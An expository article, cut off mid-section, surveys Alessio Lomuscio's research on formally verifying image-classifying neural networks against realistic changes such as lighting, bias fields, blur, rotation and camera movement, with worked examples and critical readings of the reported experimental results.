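# Alessio Lomuscio's work on verifying vision networks against realistic image changes

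## What it means to verify a vision network, and why pixel distance is a poor measure

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which it does not. For image networks, the set usually consists of altered versions of one photograph, such as a road sign made slightly darker or with sensor noise added. The practical value of a proof depends on how closely these alterations match the changes that occur in real camera images.

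Alessio Lomuscio has worked on that match since 2018. His own page lists him as Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London and holder of a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies. According to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, he founded the company Safe Intelligence in 2021 and is its Chief Technology Officer.

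Lomuscio's papers give practical reasons for wanting proofs as well as tests. Many of the systems he studies are safety-critical. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021), which examines two Boeing networks, stresses the "stringent safety requirements" such networks must meet. Aviation regulators already accept formal methods for ordinary software, and in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018), Kouvaros and Lomuscio expected certification of autonomous systems to call for them too. According to *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues), tests and simulation fall short of the deterministic guarantees that certification typically requires. Brightness, for example, varies continuously, so there are infinitely many untested levels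 between any two that an engineer tests.

### The verification problem

Take a network $N$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to establish whether

$$\forall x \in X:\; N(x) \in Y.$$

Together, $X$ and $Y$ form the specification. In most of this work, a finite list of linear inequalities describes each set, because solvers handle such inequalities well.

The specification that the field studies most is local robustness. Here $X$ is a perturbation set, meaning the altered versions of one image $x_0$ that the network must classify alike, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which the score for $x_0$'s class beats every other score. The usual perturbation set is the L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

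$$X = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

Each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of its neighbours. The property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not carry over to any other photograph. Studies therefore report how many images in a sample they could prove robust.

### How a verifier works

Most vision networks alternate weighted sums, which are linear, with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The graph of a ReLU is two straight pieces joined at a corner. If every unit stays on one piece, the whole network is a linear function, so nearly all the difficulty of verifying the network comes from accounting for which piece each unit is on.

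Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote that choice into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with weighted sum $z$ and output $y$ they add a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta),$$

where $M$ is a sufficiently large constant. Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y = z$, and setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = 0$. A last group of constraints demands that some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If the solver finds a solution, its values spell out a counterexample. If it shows that there is none, the network is robust on that set.

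Checking every combination of pieces can take too long, because $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ of them. Verifiers therefore first try to show that many units always stay on one piece. They do this by bound propagation, which computes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer.

Kouvaros and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network whose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each range over $[-1, 1]$. The first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, which both range from $-2$ to $2$, and applies a ReLU to each. Because each ReLU's input $z$ can be negative or positive, the method bounds its output between two straight lines, $0$ below and $z/2 + 1$ above. The next layer adds the two outputs. The upper lines add up to $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3, and the lower lines add up to 0, so the total lies between 0 and 3. A ReLU that receives this total always passes it through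 unchanged, so it is "stable" and needs no binary variable.

The bound of 3 is correct but loose, since the total never exceeds 2. If the specification required the total to stay below 2.5, bound propagation alone could not prove that it does, but branch and bound could. This method splits a ReLU into its two pieces, computes new bounds for each half of the problem, and splits again where the bounds are still too weak. Splitting both units here leaves four linear cases, and the largest value in any of them is 2, which proves that the total stays below 2.5.

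Such a search is complete, meaning that given enough time it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier stops after computing the bounds, which is much faster but leaves some true properties unproved. In practice even a complete verifier has a time limit, so each image in an experiment has three possible outcomes: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or undecided.

Most experiments in Lomuscio's papers on image changes use one of two tools from his group, VENUS or VeriNet. VENUS began in 2018 as an implementation of the MILP encoding. Later versions first split ReLU units and compute bounds, then pass what remains unresolved to the commercial solver Gurobi. VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio, combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

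Neither tool entered the latest VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, though Safe Intelligence helped pay for its computing. The contest grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to thirteen tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, decided 3,108.

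Network size is less of an obstacle than it was. The winner proved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems alter only a few pixels. On two sets of mid-sized image classifiers, it decided 160 of 200 problems and 177 of 200. It decided only 38 of 60 in another set, which the organisers had drawn partly from problems it had earlier failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. The networks in that set were trained with a method that Lomuscio co-developed to make proofs easier, but the method lowers their accuracy. One of them classifies 57% of its test images correctly, and only 35% are provably still classified correctly when each pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 grey levels.

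Most of the competition's image problems still use the L-infinity ball or something close to it. Even the benchmark on camera motion gives the verifier a separate precomputed range for each pixel, based on camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Why the ball is the wrong shape

In their 2018 paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a small example to show why pixel distance is a poor measure. They took a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and made two altered copies, one brighter and one with random noise added. The L-infinity distance from the original was 17.16 for the brightened digit and 16.02 for the noisy one.

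Any ball around the original that contains the brightened digit therefore contains the noisy one too. The brightened digit is plainly the same digit, but the authors consider the right label for the noisy one less clear. A network that failed on the noisy digit would fail the specification, but that failure would not show how the network handles changes in lighting. Shrinking the ball to exclude the noisy digit would exclude the brightened one first, so a proof on the smaller ball would not cover that change in lighting. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed defining the set of images by the transformation itself, with a range for its parameters.

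Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to pixel distance in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, which Lomuscio co-wrote with engineers at the aircraft company Joby Aviation. They observe that most points in the space of possible images are noise. They argue that a pixel-distance ball large enough to include a changed viewpoint also includes images that no change of viewpoint could produce, which makes the resulting bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

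A proof on a ball large enough to include the brightened image would be stronger, since it would cover every other image in the ball too. But for a network of industrial size, such a proof often does not exist, as Lomuscio's group found with Boeing.

### The runway network

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) studies a prototype Boeing system for automatic landing. A camera on the aircraft photographs the runway, and a U-Net, a type of network that labels images pixel by pixel, finds 16 points on the runway: four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. A geometric algorithm then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation by comparing where the points appear in the image with their known locations on the ground. The algorithm is sensitive to mismatched points,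 so an error in the U-Net can make the whole estimate wrong.

The network has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. Its input is a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels. VENUS had supported only networks whose layers run in a single sequence, so the researchers had to overhaul it to handle the U-Net's branching connections. They also made it compute quick, loose bounds first and use the slower, tighter ones only for units whose linear piece was still undetermined.

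The specification required each of the 16 points to stay at exactly the pixel where the network had placed it on the unaltered image. The experiment used 20 randomly drawn images, with a three-hour limit for each problem.

| Change | Largest size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (added to every pixel) | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
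| Contrast (multiplies every pixel) | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise (L-infinity ball) | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

VENUS could not prove any image robust to noise of 0.001, but it proved 16 images robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.05, which can change every pixel by fifty times as much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an eight-bit image.

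A brightness change has one parameter, the amount $\alpha$ added to every pixel, so the altered images form a straight line segment through the original. The ball has 12,544 independent directions, one per pixel. To contain the whole brightness segment, it would need a radius of 0.05, and it would then also contain every counterexample to noise of 0.001. All three kinds of change were tested on the same 20 images, so at least four of the eight images that failed under noise must be among the 16 that VENUS proved for brightness. No verifier could prove the network robust on the larger ball for those four images.

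Verifying a network along the brightness line is also easier than verifying it over the ball. Along the line, the weighted sum of a first-layer unit with weights $w_i$ changes by $\alpha \sum_i w_i$, so positive and negative weights cancel. Inside the ball, the sum can change by as much as $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, because the worst image raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the rest. For example, a uniform brightness shift doesn't change the output of a simple edge-detecting filter with a weight of 8 at the centre and −1 at each of the eight neighbours, but noise of 0.001 per pixel can change it by up to 0.016 in either direction. Narrower ranges leave more ReLU units stable, so the verifier has fewer units to split into cases.

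VENUS proved every case at a noise level of $10^{-8}$ and none at 0.001, which leaves a wide gap between the two. The 12 undecided images may or may not be robust. A shift of one pixel in one of 16 points breaks the specification, so a refutation does not necessarily mean a bad landing. The experiments count shifted points but do not compute the error in the aircraft's estimated position. Kouvaros and colleagues still think such errors are likely in use, because many of the counterexamples look identical to the original image.

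They also tried adding noise only in patches around the 16 points, which is closer to what happens when part of the scene is obscured. With patches of size 2, the network was provably robust on all the images at a noise level of 0.01, ten times the level at which VENUS had failed with noise over the full image. With patches of size 64, it was robust on none of them.

Where proof does not scale, the paper suggests pairing it with lighter checks that run while the system operates, and cites work on monitoring which neurons are active. Such a monitor gives no guarantee before take-off, but it might still catch some inputs that a verifier had no time to rule out.

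## Lighting and blur written as extra network layers

In 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed defining the image set by a transformation. They tested only one tiny network, which failed on almost every image, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. But they encoded the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, and Lomuscio's later work on lighting and blur still uses this method.

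They named the property local transformational robustness. Take a classifier $CNN$, an image $im$, and a transformation $T$ whose parameters $d$ range over a domain $D$. The classifier is robust in this sense if

$$CNN(T[d](im)) = CNN(im) \quad \text{for every } d \in D,$$

where $T[d](im)$ is the image after the transformation with parameters $d$. For a shift of the image, $d$ is a pair of numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. The engineer chooses $D$, and can leave out settings that make no sense, such as a brightness so low that every pixel turns black.

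### How a transformation becomes a layer

The extra layers take the parameters of the lighting or blur change as input, compute the altered image and pass it to the original network. The unaltered image is a known constant, so the verifier searches over the parameters, whereas in the usual setup it searches over images.

Contrast and brightness are the easy case. A pixel of value $p$ becomes $\mu p + \nu$, where $\mu$ sets the contrast and $\nu$ the brightness. This is linear in $\mu$ and $\nu$ because $p$ is known. For example, a pixel of 0.4 becomes $0.4\mu + \nu$. The new layer is therefore an ordinary weighted sum, with the pixel values as the weights on $\mu$.

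Shifting or scaling an image doesn't change its pixels in proportion to the parameter $d$, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio list every allowed value of $d$ and give each one a binary variable $\delta_d$. The constraint $\sum_d \delta_d = 1$ selects exactly one value. Each new pixel is the sum, over all listed $d$, of $\delta_d$ times the value the pixel would take under $d$. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction need nine variables, and shifts of up to nine pixels need 361. Scaling works the same way with whole-number factors. Subsampling by $d$ replaces each $d \times d$ block with its average, while zooming copies each pixel into a $d \times d$ block.

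These formulas are linear only when the incoming pixels are known numbers. The 2018 theorem is also meant to cover chains of transformations, but the second step in a chain multiplies one unknown by another. Standard extra constraints can handle a product that involves a binary variable, but the paper does not include them.

A list of 361 whole-pixel shifts does not really need a verifier, since one could run the network on all 361 images. But real cameras also move by fractions of a pixel, and the value at an in-between position is a mixture of neighbouring pixels. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to encode this interpolation exactly and found that it took far too many binary variables. Instead, they added one more layer that lets every pixel differ from its computed value by up to a radius $\rho$, which requires only two inequalities per pixel.

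That layer is a small L-infinity ball around each shifted image, and it has the same problem as pixel distance. Suppose a black pixel (0) sits next to a white one (1). A shift of half a pixel produces 0.5, so the ball must have a radius of at least 0.5 to include the result. But a ball of that radius around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image, which a classifier can give only one label, so the classifier could never be robust for two different digits. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest a radius equal to the variance of the image, which is never more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too small for the sharp edge, and the ball still includes speckled images that no shift could produce.

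Their theorem states that the network is robust if and only if the MILP has no solution. The proof covers the listed transformations but not the extra ball. With the ball added, the network is still robust to all the listed transformations if the MILP has no solution, but a solution may be an image that the transformation cannot produce.

### The 2018 experiment

The test network had 1,481 nodes and classified 93% of MNIST digits correctly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio picked 100 images it had classified correctly and gave VENUS 200 seconds for each problem. VENUS could not prove any image robust to shifts, even of a single pixel, although it decided only 5 of the 100 cases for that smallest range. For each other kind of change, it proved at most 7 images robust.

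In the lighting tests, VENUS reached a verdict on all 100 images and found the network not robust on 98 of them. Brightness was raised by between 0.01 and 0.03 and the contrast factor ranged from 0.99 to 1.01, changes that people would hardly notice. The authors conclude that the network is brittle, which may well be right. But they don't report the radius $\rho$ or whether the extra ball was switched on for these tests, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from lighting and how many from pixel noise.

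The scaling results have a different problem.

| Scale factors | Subsampling: robust | Subsampling: undecided | Zooming: robust | Zooming: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 to 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 to 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

An image that is robust for all factors from 2 to 9 is also robust for factors from 2 to 7. So the 7 images that passed subsampling on the wider range should have either passed or timed out on the narrower one, but none passed there and only 5 were undecided. Zooming has the same problem, with 7 images robust on the wider range and at most 5 that could be robust on the narrower one. If the images and settings were the same throughout, these figures are inconsistent. A copying error might explain part of this, because the subsampling entry for 2 to 9 is identical to the zooming entry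 beside it, including the average running time.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also tried using counterexamples as training data. A network trained on the 60,000 standard MNIST images classified 19% of transformed digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 26% after they added more than 10,000 transformed images generated by VENUS to the training set. They did not compare this with adding randomly transformed images, which take much less computation to make, so the verifier may not have contributed to the gain.

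### Uneven lighting

Real lighting seldom changes by the same amount everywhere. A lamp to one side brightens one half of a scene more than the other, and imperfections in an MRI scanner's magnetic equipment leave smooth light and dark patches across a scan. Medical imaging researchers model such patches with a bias field, a smooth function that multiplies each pixel by a factor depending on its position. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, turned bias fields into a network layer. For an image of $n \times m$ pixels, a third-order field changes the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ to

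$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} \sum_{t=0}^{3} \sum_{g=0}^{3} a_{t,g} \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^t \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^g.$$

The powers in the formula are powers of the pixel's position, which is known, as is $x_{ij}$. The only unknowns are the 16 coefficients $a_{t,g}$, and the formula is linear in them. If every coefficient except $a_{0,0}$ is zero, the field is a plain contrast change. A nonzero $a_{0,1}$ adds a gradient from left to right.

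Henriksen and colleagues added this layer to VeriNet and analysed networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU units. The networks classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), larger photographs (ImageNet) and MRI scans. The largest network had over 4,000 times as many units as the 2018 network had nodes.

Some of the gain came from running on graphics processors. The extension also let VeriNet split the input, cutting the range of a coefficient in half and verifying each half separately. With 16 inputs or fewer, this quickly produces pieces so small that the inputs to most ReLU units stay on one side of zero. Splitting would be impractical for an L-infinity ball, where each of several thousand pixels has its own range.

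A verifier cannot prove a network robust if it isn't, so Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, trained networks to withstand bias fields. For each training image, their program puts the bias-field layer in front of the network and computes an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the right one's. It adds that bound to the ordinary training loss, so that training favours networks whose robustness is easy to prove. Unlike the 2018 encoding, it also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, using the formula $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, because a strong field can push a pixel's value above 1.

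The main question was how to compute the bounds. The leading method for training against pixel noise relied partly on interval propagation, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that interval propagation gives the same output bounds for a brightness change of up to $\lambda$ as for an L-infinity ball of radius $\lambda$. After the first layer, the intervals still allow every pixel to change by up to $\lambda$ but no longer require all pixels to change by the same amount. For example, a uniform brightness change doesn't affect an edge-detecting filter whose weights sum to zero, but interval propagation would still give that filter the same range as under pixel noise. Encoding the transformation correctly therefore gains nothing if the bounding method then discards the connection between pixels.

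Their replacement stores each bound as a linear formula in the bias-field coefficients, so positive and negative weights can still cancel. The formulas get longer as the number of inputs grows, but 16 coefficients are few enough for this to be practical. The table compares the resulting networks at the largest perturbation they tried.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: provably robust | MRI: accuracy | MRI: provably robust |
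|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| With interval bounds | 46.3% | 35.2% | 87.4% | 44.3% |
| With linear-formula bounds | 76.6% | 62.9% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

The MRI network sorts slices of brain scans into four tumour classes, and the new training made nearly every test image provable while barely reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about six points. Giving the robustness term four times the weight raised the provable share on CIFAR-10 to 66.1%. The "up to 31%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between this figure and 35.2%. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 data took more than eight times as long as in ordinary training.

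The zeros for ordinary training in the table mean that the bounds did not prove any of the images robust. Some may still be robust, because the check was incomplete. Henriksen and Lomuscio give the perturbation size as $\varepsilon = 40$, without a unit. The constant coefficient ranges over $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ and the others over $[-\varepsilon/15, \varepsilon/15]$, which makes sense only if $\varepsilon$ is a percentage. The constant part of the field would then run from 0.6 to 1.4, a large change in lighting.

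### Blur and sharpening

All these layers require the altered pixels to be linear in the parameters, and some natural descriptions of image changes are not. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) modelled haze, contrast and blur in *DeepCert*, a project separate from Lomuscio's. Their haze formula mixes each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$ as $(1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon C$, which is linear in the haze level $\epsilon$. Their contrast formula divides by $1-\epsilon$, and their blur widens a bell-shaped set of weights as $\epsilon$ grows, so neither is linear in $\epsilon$. They verified haze formally and only tested the other two.

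For one speed-limit sign, Paterson and colleagues found that the first of two small networks failed at a haze level of 0.623 and the second at 0.525. Under pixel noise, the first failed sooner, at 0.002 compared with 0.006 for the second. An engineer who chose between them by robustness to pixel noise would have picked the network that was less robust to haze on that sign.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, made blur linear by describing it differently. Blurring software replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, and the small grid of weights is called a kernel. A box blur of size 3 uses nine weights of 1/9. A sharpening kernel has 2 in the middle and −1/4 at the four nearest neighbours. Applying a kernel $K$ to an image $I$ is a convolution, written $I * K$. Let the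 weights depend linearly on some parameters $z_i$:

$$K = \sum_i A_i z_i + B,$$

where the $A_i$ and $B$ are fixed grids of numbers. Because convolution is itself linear,

$$I * K = \sum_i (I * A_i)\, z_i + I * B.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except the $z_i$ is known in advance. The program uses ordinary library code to convolve the image once with each fixed grid, and the results become the weights and constants of the layer in front of the network.

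Their kernels have one parameter $z$, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full effect). For motion blur of size 3 at 45 degrees, the full kernel averages three pixels along a diagonal, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a pixel is 0.9 and its two neighbours on that diagonal are 0.3 and 0.6, convolving with $B$ gives 0.9 and convolving with $A$ gives $-0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = -0.3$. The blurred pixel is therefore $0.9 - 0.3z$. At full strength ($z = 1$), it is 0.6, the average of the three pixels.

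At $z = 0.5$ the formula gives an even blend of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a streak half as long. Covering shorter streaks takes separate runs with smaller kernels, or a kernel with more parameters, which the mathematics allows but Brückner and Lomuscio did not try. A single kernel also blurs the whole picture equally, but when a car moves in front of a still background, only the car blurs.

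They ran VENUS on ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. The table shows how many images VENUS proved robust for all strengths from zero to the maximum shown.

| Change | Size 3, up to 0.2 | Size 3, up to 1 | Size 9, up to 0.2 | Size 9, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
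| Motion blur, 0° | 47 | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |

VENUS decided every case, so each image not counted as verified in a table cell has a real counterexample. It took between one and five minutes per image on average. With a single parameter, input splitting only has to divide one interval. The mildest box blur in the table leaves 82% of the weight on the original pixel, yet it changed the network's answer on four images. A full-strength blur of size 9 removes most of the detail from a 32-pixel-wide image, so the 40 failures there are less worrying.

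For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented an older, more general method from Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022). It lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood. A weighted average of the neighbours always stays within that range, so a proof would cover every blur of the given size, including those from curved shakes or in untested directions. It would not cover sharpening, whose negative weights can push a pixel outside the range. On ResNet18, this method proved none of the 50 images robust at any kernel size.

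The worked example suggests why. If the other six pixels around the centre lie between 0.3 and 0.9, the general method lets the centre pixel fall to 0.3, while the 45-degree blur never takes it below 0.6. A bigger problem is that the general method lets each pixel vary separately. One pixel can take the value of its brightest neighbour while the next takes the value of its darkest, which no single blur does. VENUS found a counterexample of this general kind for all 50 images, but those counterexamples need not look like blur. The runs with specific kernels proved that most of the same network's answers are unchanged by mild blurring.

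The tighter method needs a separate run for every kernel and gives no guarantee for the kernels in between. Brückner and Lomuscio tried four directions of motion blur, and on three small MNIST networks the results varied widely by direction. At size 9 and full strength, VENUS proved 36 of 45 cases for blur at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees, so a proof for one direction of camera shake is weak evidence about another.

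## Rotation, scaling and camera movement bounded pixel by pixel

Each altered pixel is linear in the parameter for lighting changes and blur, but not for rotation, which changes where in the original image each pixel gets its value. The 2018 encoding avoided this problem by listing whole-pixel shifts and whole-number scale factors. Later methods cover continuous ranges of angles and distances by bounding each pixel's value from above and below.

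### A pixel's value as a function of the angle

To rotate an image, software goes through the pixels of the new image one by one. For each pixel, it applies the inverse rotation to find the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software mixes the values of the four pixels around it (bilinear interpolation). If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way across the square between those pixels and a fraction $b$ of the way up, the new value is

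$$(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11}.$$

Let $G(\kappa)$ be the value of one new pixel when the transformation parameter, here the angle, is $\kappa$. Each pixel has its own $G$. As the angle grows, the matching point moves along an arc, so $a$ and $b$ both vary with the sine and cosine of the angle. The formula multiplies $a$ and $b$, which makes $G$ curved. When the point crosses into the next square, a different set of four pixels supplies the value, and $G$ has a kink.

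Verifiers need linear constraints, so they have to enclose each curve between straight lines. The simplest enclosure is an interval from the curve's lowest value to its highest. For example, if a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background shifts to the right by $t$ pixels, with $t$ between 0 and 2, three columns of pixels change, and each takes values from 0 to 1. In any row, the three values add up to 1, but the intervals also allow all three pixels to be white at once, or all black.

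Bounds that depend on $t$ keep some of this connection, because the same $t$ applies to every pixel. But one straight line above the curve and one below can still be loose. The middle column goes from black to white and back to black, so its value is $1 - |t-1|$. The best single upper line is the constant 1, which is no tighter than the interval. Two upper lines, $t$ and $2-t$, follow the curve exactly and halve the enclosed area. The lower bound stays at 0 because the enclosure must be convex, so it still contains values that the pixel doesn't take at a given $t$.

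*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced the single linear bounds in a tool called DeepG. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2 degrees and sheared (slanted) by up to 2%, DeepG proved 54.2% of cases, and intervals proved none. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG proved 87.8% and intervals proved 7.1%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Lomuscio co-wrote, introduced bounds with two pieces.

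### Fitting the lines and moving them to safety

Both methods first fit lines to a pixel's values at sampled parameters, then shift the lines far enough to be valid over the whole parameter range. In DeepG's example, the pixel belongs to an image of a digit that is rotated by 0 to 45 degrees. At five sampled angles $\varphi$ between 0.1 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best lower line for these samples is $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$, which touches the first and last values and stays below the others. Between samples or beyond them, the line can still rise above the curve. A search finds an angle where the line is 0.08 above the curve and guarantees that the largest such error is at most 0.02 more. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, which does not rise above the curve at any angle in the range.

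Batten and colleagues divide the parameter range into parts $\mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_q$ and fit one line in each. For a lower bound, they solve a linear program for each part $j$:

$$\min_{w_j,\, b_j}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\kappa_i \in \mathcal{B}_j}\big(G(\kappa_i) - (w_j\kappa_i + b_j)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j\kappa_i + b_j \le G(\kappa_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N.$$

Each part of the range has its own line, which should be as close as possible to the samples in that part but must stay below the samples across the whole range. At each point, the lower bound is the highest of these lines. The experiments used two parts, and only one of the two bounds had a bend.

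The next step is to find how far this bound rises above the curve. The violation is

$$f(\kappa) = \max_j\,(w_j\kappa + b_j) - G(\kappa),$$

and its maximum is hard to compute exactly because $G$ is curved and kinked. But $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how steeply it can rise or fall. On an interval $[\kappa_1, \kappa_2]$, this gives

$$f(\kappa) \le \tfrac12\big(f(\kappa_1) + f(\kappa_2)\big) + \tfrac{L}{2}(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1).$$

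This version of the formula, which starts from the two ends, comes from Durand and colleagues. Batten and colleagues start from the midpoint.

Suppose the violation is 0 at both ends of $[0,1]$ and 0.02 in the middle, and $L = 0.2$. Before any splitting, the formula limits the violation to $0 + 0.1 = 0.1$. Splitting at the middle gives two halves, each with the limit $0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search continues until no limit exceeds the largest violation found by more than 0.01. The largest found so far is 0.02, so both halves must be split again. The search can drop any piece whose limit is already low enough, and it stops by the time the pieces are a sixteenth wide, because the slope then adds at most 0.00625. If 0.02 is still the largest violation found, lowering the bound by 0.03 makes it valid on the whole range.

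Splitting the input would also tighten the bounds, but the verifier would have to run in full on every piece. With piecewise linear bounds, it runs only once, after some extra linear programs are solved.

### What the tighter bounds proved

Batten and colleagues compared the two kinds of bounds on 50 MNIST images, using VENUS with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The gain was largest on a convolutional network:

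| Change | Proved, single lines | Proved, two pieces | Undecided, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (10°) | 20% | 48% | 52% |
| Shear (0.2) | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Scaling (1.3) | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Translation (0.15) | 0% | 32% | 68% |

The paper gives no unit for translation. If it is pixels, as in the DeepG paper, 0.15 is a very small shift.

Over-approximation can produce false counterexamples, as results on a two-layer network show. With single-line bounds, VENUS proved the network robust to shear on 20% of the 50 images and refuted robustness on the other 80%. With two-piece bounds, it proved 26% and refuted the other 74%. So for at least three images, the "counterexample" found with single lines came from the gap between the bounds and the true curves. It could not have been a sheared image, because the network is provably robust to shear on those images. Some of the other refutations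 may have the same cause. On a six-layer network, the two-piece bounds raised the refuted share for translation from 26% to 74%.

On the CIFAR-10 test with 2 degrees of rotation and 2% shear, the new method proved 66.0% of images robust, compared with DeepG's 54.2%. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that most of this gain came from the verifier, since VENUS already proved 65.0% with single lines. They had split the problem into four smaller ones, and most curves are nearly straight over a short range, so adding a bend to each line helped little.

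The comparison with DeepG may not be like for like either. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives DeepG's result on this test as 39.0%. That figure and 54.2% probably describe the same 39 images. Yang and colleagues count them out of 100, while Balunović and colleagues first dropped the images the network misclassified, and 39 is 54.2% of 72. Neither 65.0% nor 66.0% is a whole number of images out of 72, so Batten and colleagues may have used a different sample.

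Yang and colleagues went back to plain intervals. They made the ranges very narrow, computed the intervals on a graphics processor and trained the network so that intervals would be enough to prove it robust. On the same CIFAR-10 test, their network classified 70.1% of all 10,000 test images correctly and was proved robust on 51.0%, at about a quarter of a second per image. DeepG took 19 seconds per image on its own network. They also trained a network that predicts a car's steering angle. For camera images rotated by up to 2 degrees, the guaranteed average error fell from 98 degrees with ordinary training to 8 degrees with theirs, and the ordinary error fell slightly too. When the network can be retrained, this looks like a better use of effort than tightening the bounds. Tighter bounds are still useful for assessing a network that won't be retrained.

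### Moving the camera

Turning or moving a camera changes perspective, which no combination of rotation, scaling, shear and translation of the flat image can reproduce. Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise linear method to this case in 2026. They assume a camera without lens distortion and a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps positions in one image to positions in the other:

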